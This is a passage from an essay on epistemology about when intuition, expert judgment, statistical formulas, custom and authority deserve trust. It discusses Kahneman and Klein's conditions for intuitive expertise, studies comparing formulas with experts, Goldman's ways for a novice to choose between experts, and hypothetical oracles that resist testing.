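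Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. He and Klein tried to work out where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they largely didn't. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold:

- the situation contains regular clues to what will happen; and
- the expert has had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, in learning those clues.

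Firefighters and chess players often meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead usually don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that experts can feel equally confident whether or not the conditions are met, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor with an excellent record of sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

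In many professions, a simple formula does at least as well as an expert. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted outcomes such as diagnoses or behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did so in only 6 to 16 per cent. Later reviews found similar results. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that formulas were 13 per cent more accurate than mental health practitioners in the most rigorous studies. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) looked at predictions of job performance. These had a correlation of 0.28 with later performance when assessors combined the information in their heads, and 0.44 when a formula combined it.

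These results count against deliberation as well as intuition, since formulas are also more accurate than experts who think carefully about a case. But researchers usually set a formula's weights by checking what happened in past cases, so it is more accurate because it makes better use of evidence. A formula can also leave out a fact that matters. Paul Meehl, who started this line of research in 1954, imagined one that gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and so overrule formulas that they should have followed.

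### How a novice can choose between experts

People rely on authority more than on any other alternative to reasoning. Hardly anyone can work out alone whether a drug is safe, so people ask a doctor. If two doctors disagree, choosing between them seems to require the knowledge that the patient lacks. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past records.

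A novice often can't judge an expert's premises. She may notice that one expert answers objections and another avoids them, but the first may just be the better debater. Counting experts can also mislead her. If fifty disciples would repeat whatever their teacher said, they would agree whether the teacher was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence to the teacher's own opinion.

Goldman thought that experts' track records could be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether it happens when predicted. Suppose a patient knows that one of two doctors is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, but not which is which. She learns the outcomes of ten past cases for each, and finds that Dr Adeyemi was right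 in nine and Dr Brandt in six. These results are 216 times as probable if Dr Adeyemi is the better doctor than if Dr Brandt is. The patient can therefore be nearly certain whom to trust, and get answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, without learning any medicine.

This undermines a common argument against relying on authority, that people who can't judge a question can't judge who is right about it either. But the patient still needs results she can check. If the experts disagree about a question that will take a century to settle, she has to rely on credentials and consensus, which are worth something only if they have accompanied correct answers to other questions.

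### Does reasoning always make the choice?

People mostly don't decide for themselves which prophet, custom or expert to trust. Defenders of reason sometimes argue that they have to, much as Yudkowsky did about trusting a computer program, and that none of these rivals can therefore replace reasoning. But Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, ask readers who don't believe in witchcraft whether they have ever reviewed the evidence against it. They probably haven't, because they grew up among people who didn't believe in it, just as Chinese emperors grew up among people who treated dreams as evidence and employed specialists to interpret them.

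Even standards of evidence are partly inherited. Henrich and Muthukrishna think cultural evolution gradually filtered out worse standards, largely without anyone noticing. Henrich describes something similar happening with manioc, as people copied their healthier and more successful neighbours. This process responds to results, but it isn't reasoning, because nobody had to draw a conclusion about manioc.

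People may follow custom, intuition or authority without reasoning, but they use evidence to find out whether these work better than explicit deliberation. Dufour measured the cyanide that remained after each step, and Grove's team compared the predictions of experts and formulas with what happened. Henrich's case for trusting custom over a mother's reasoning depends on chemistry and medicine that the mother didn't have.

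### What a real rival would look like

A critic could object that reason now succeeds by definition. If an oracle succeeds, we say its followers had good evidence for trusting it, and if it fails, we say they reasoned badly. We count the result in reason's favor either way, so it proves as little as the tales Titelbaum's king heard from the jester. The objection is fair if "reason" just means whatever works. It is also fair against the bare claim that choosing a method takes reasoning, because that claim gives us no more reason to choose science than the oracle at Delphi.

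The claim has more content if we decide in advance what choosing by evidence involves. A person who does this records predictions before she knows the results, counts failures as well as successes, and moves her trust to whichever methods do better. This does not guarantee that she will do well. Suppose an oracle gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time to people who trust it without question, but answers at random to anyone who keeps score. Scorekeepers will then do worse than believers all their lives. Such an oracle is logically possible, and it would be a real rival to choosing by evidence. The Naskapi hunters may have been in a milder version of this situation, if testing the bones would have led them to give up a practice that was helping them.

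If such an oracle still works when an outsider watches, she can compare the believers' results with the scorekeepers' and discover that believers do better. She would then have good evidence for not keeping score herself. If it fails whenever anyone watches, nobody could discover that it works. On an externalist view, its followers might still have justified beliefs, like BonJour's clairvoyant, but they would have no more evidence for trusting it than the followers of a worthless oracle have for trusting theirs.

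Revelation raises a different difficulty, because many of its most important claims are about things that people can't check in this life, such as whether the soul survives death. A believer could do as Croesus did and test a prophet on other questions first. If the prophet answered a thousand of them correctly, including many whose answers no human being could have known, that would be very strong evidence of an unusual source of knowledge. But a prophet who is right about everything would produce the same record as one who is right only about what people can check. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1, so how far to believe him about the soul depends on how likely it was beforehand that someone who could answer the checkable questions would also know about the soul.
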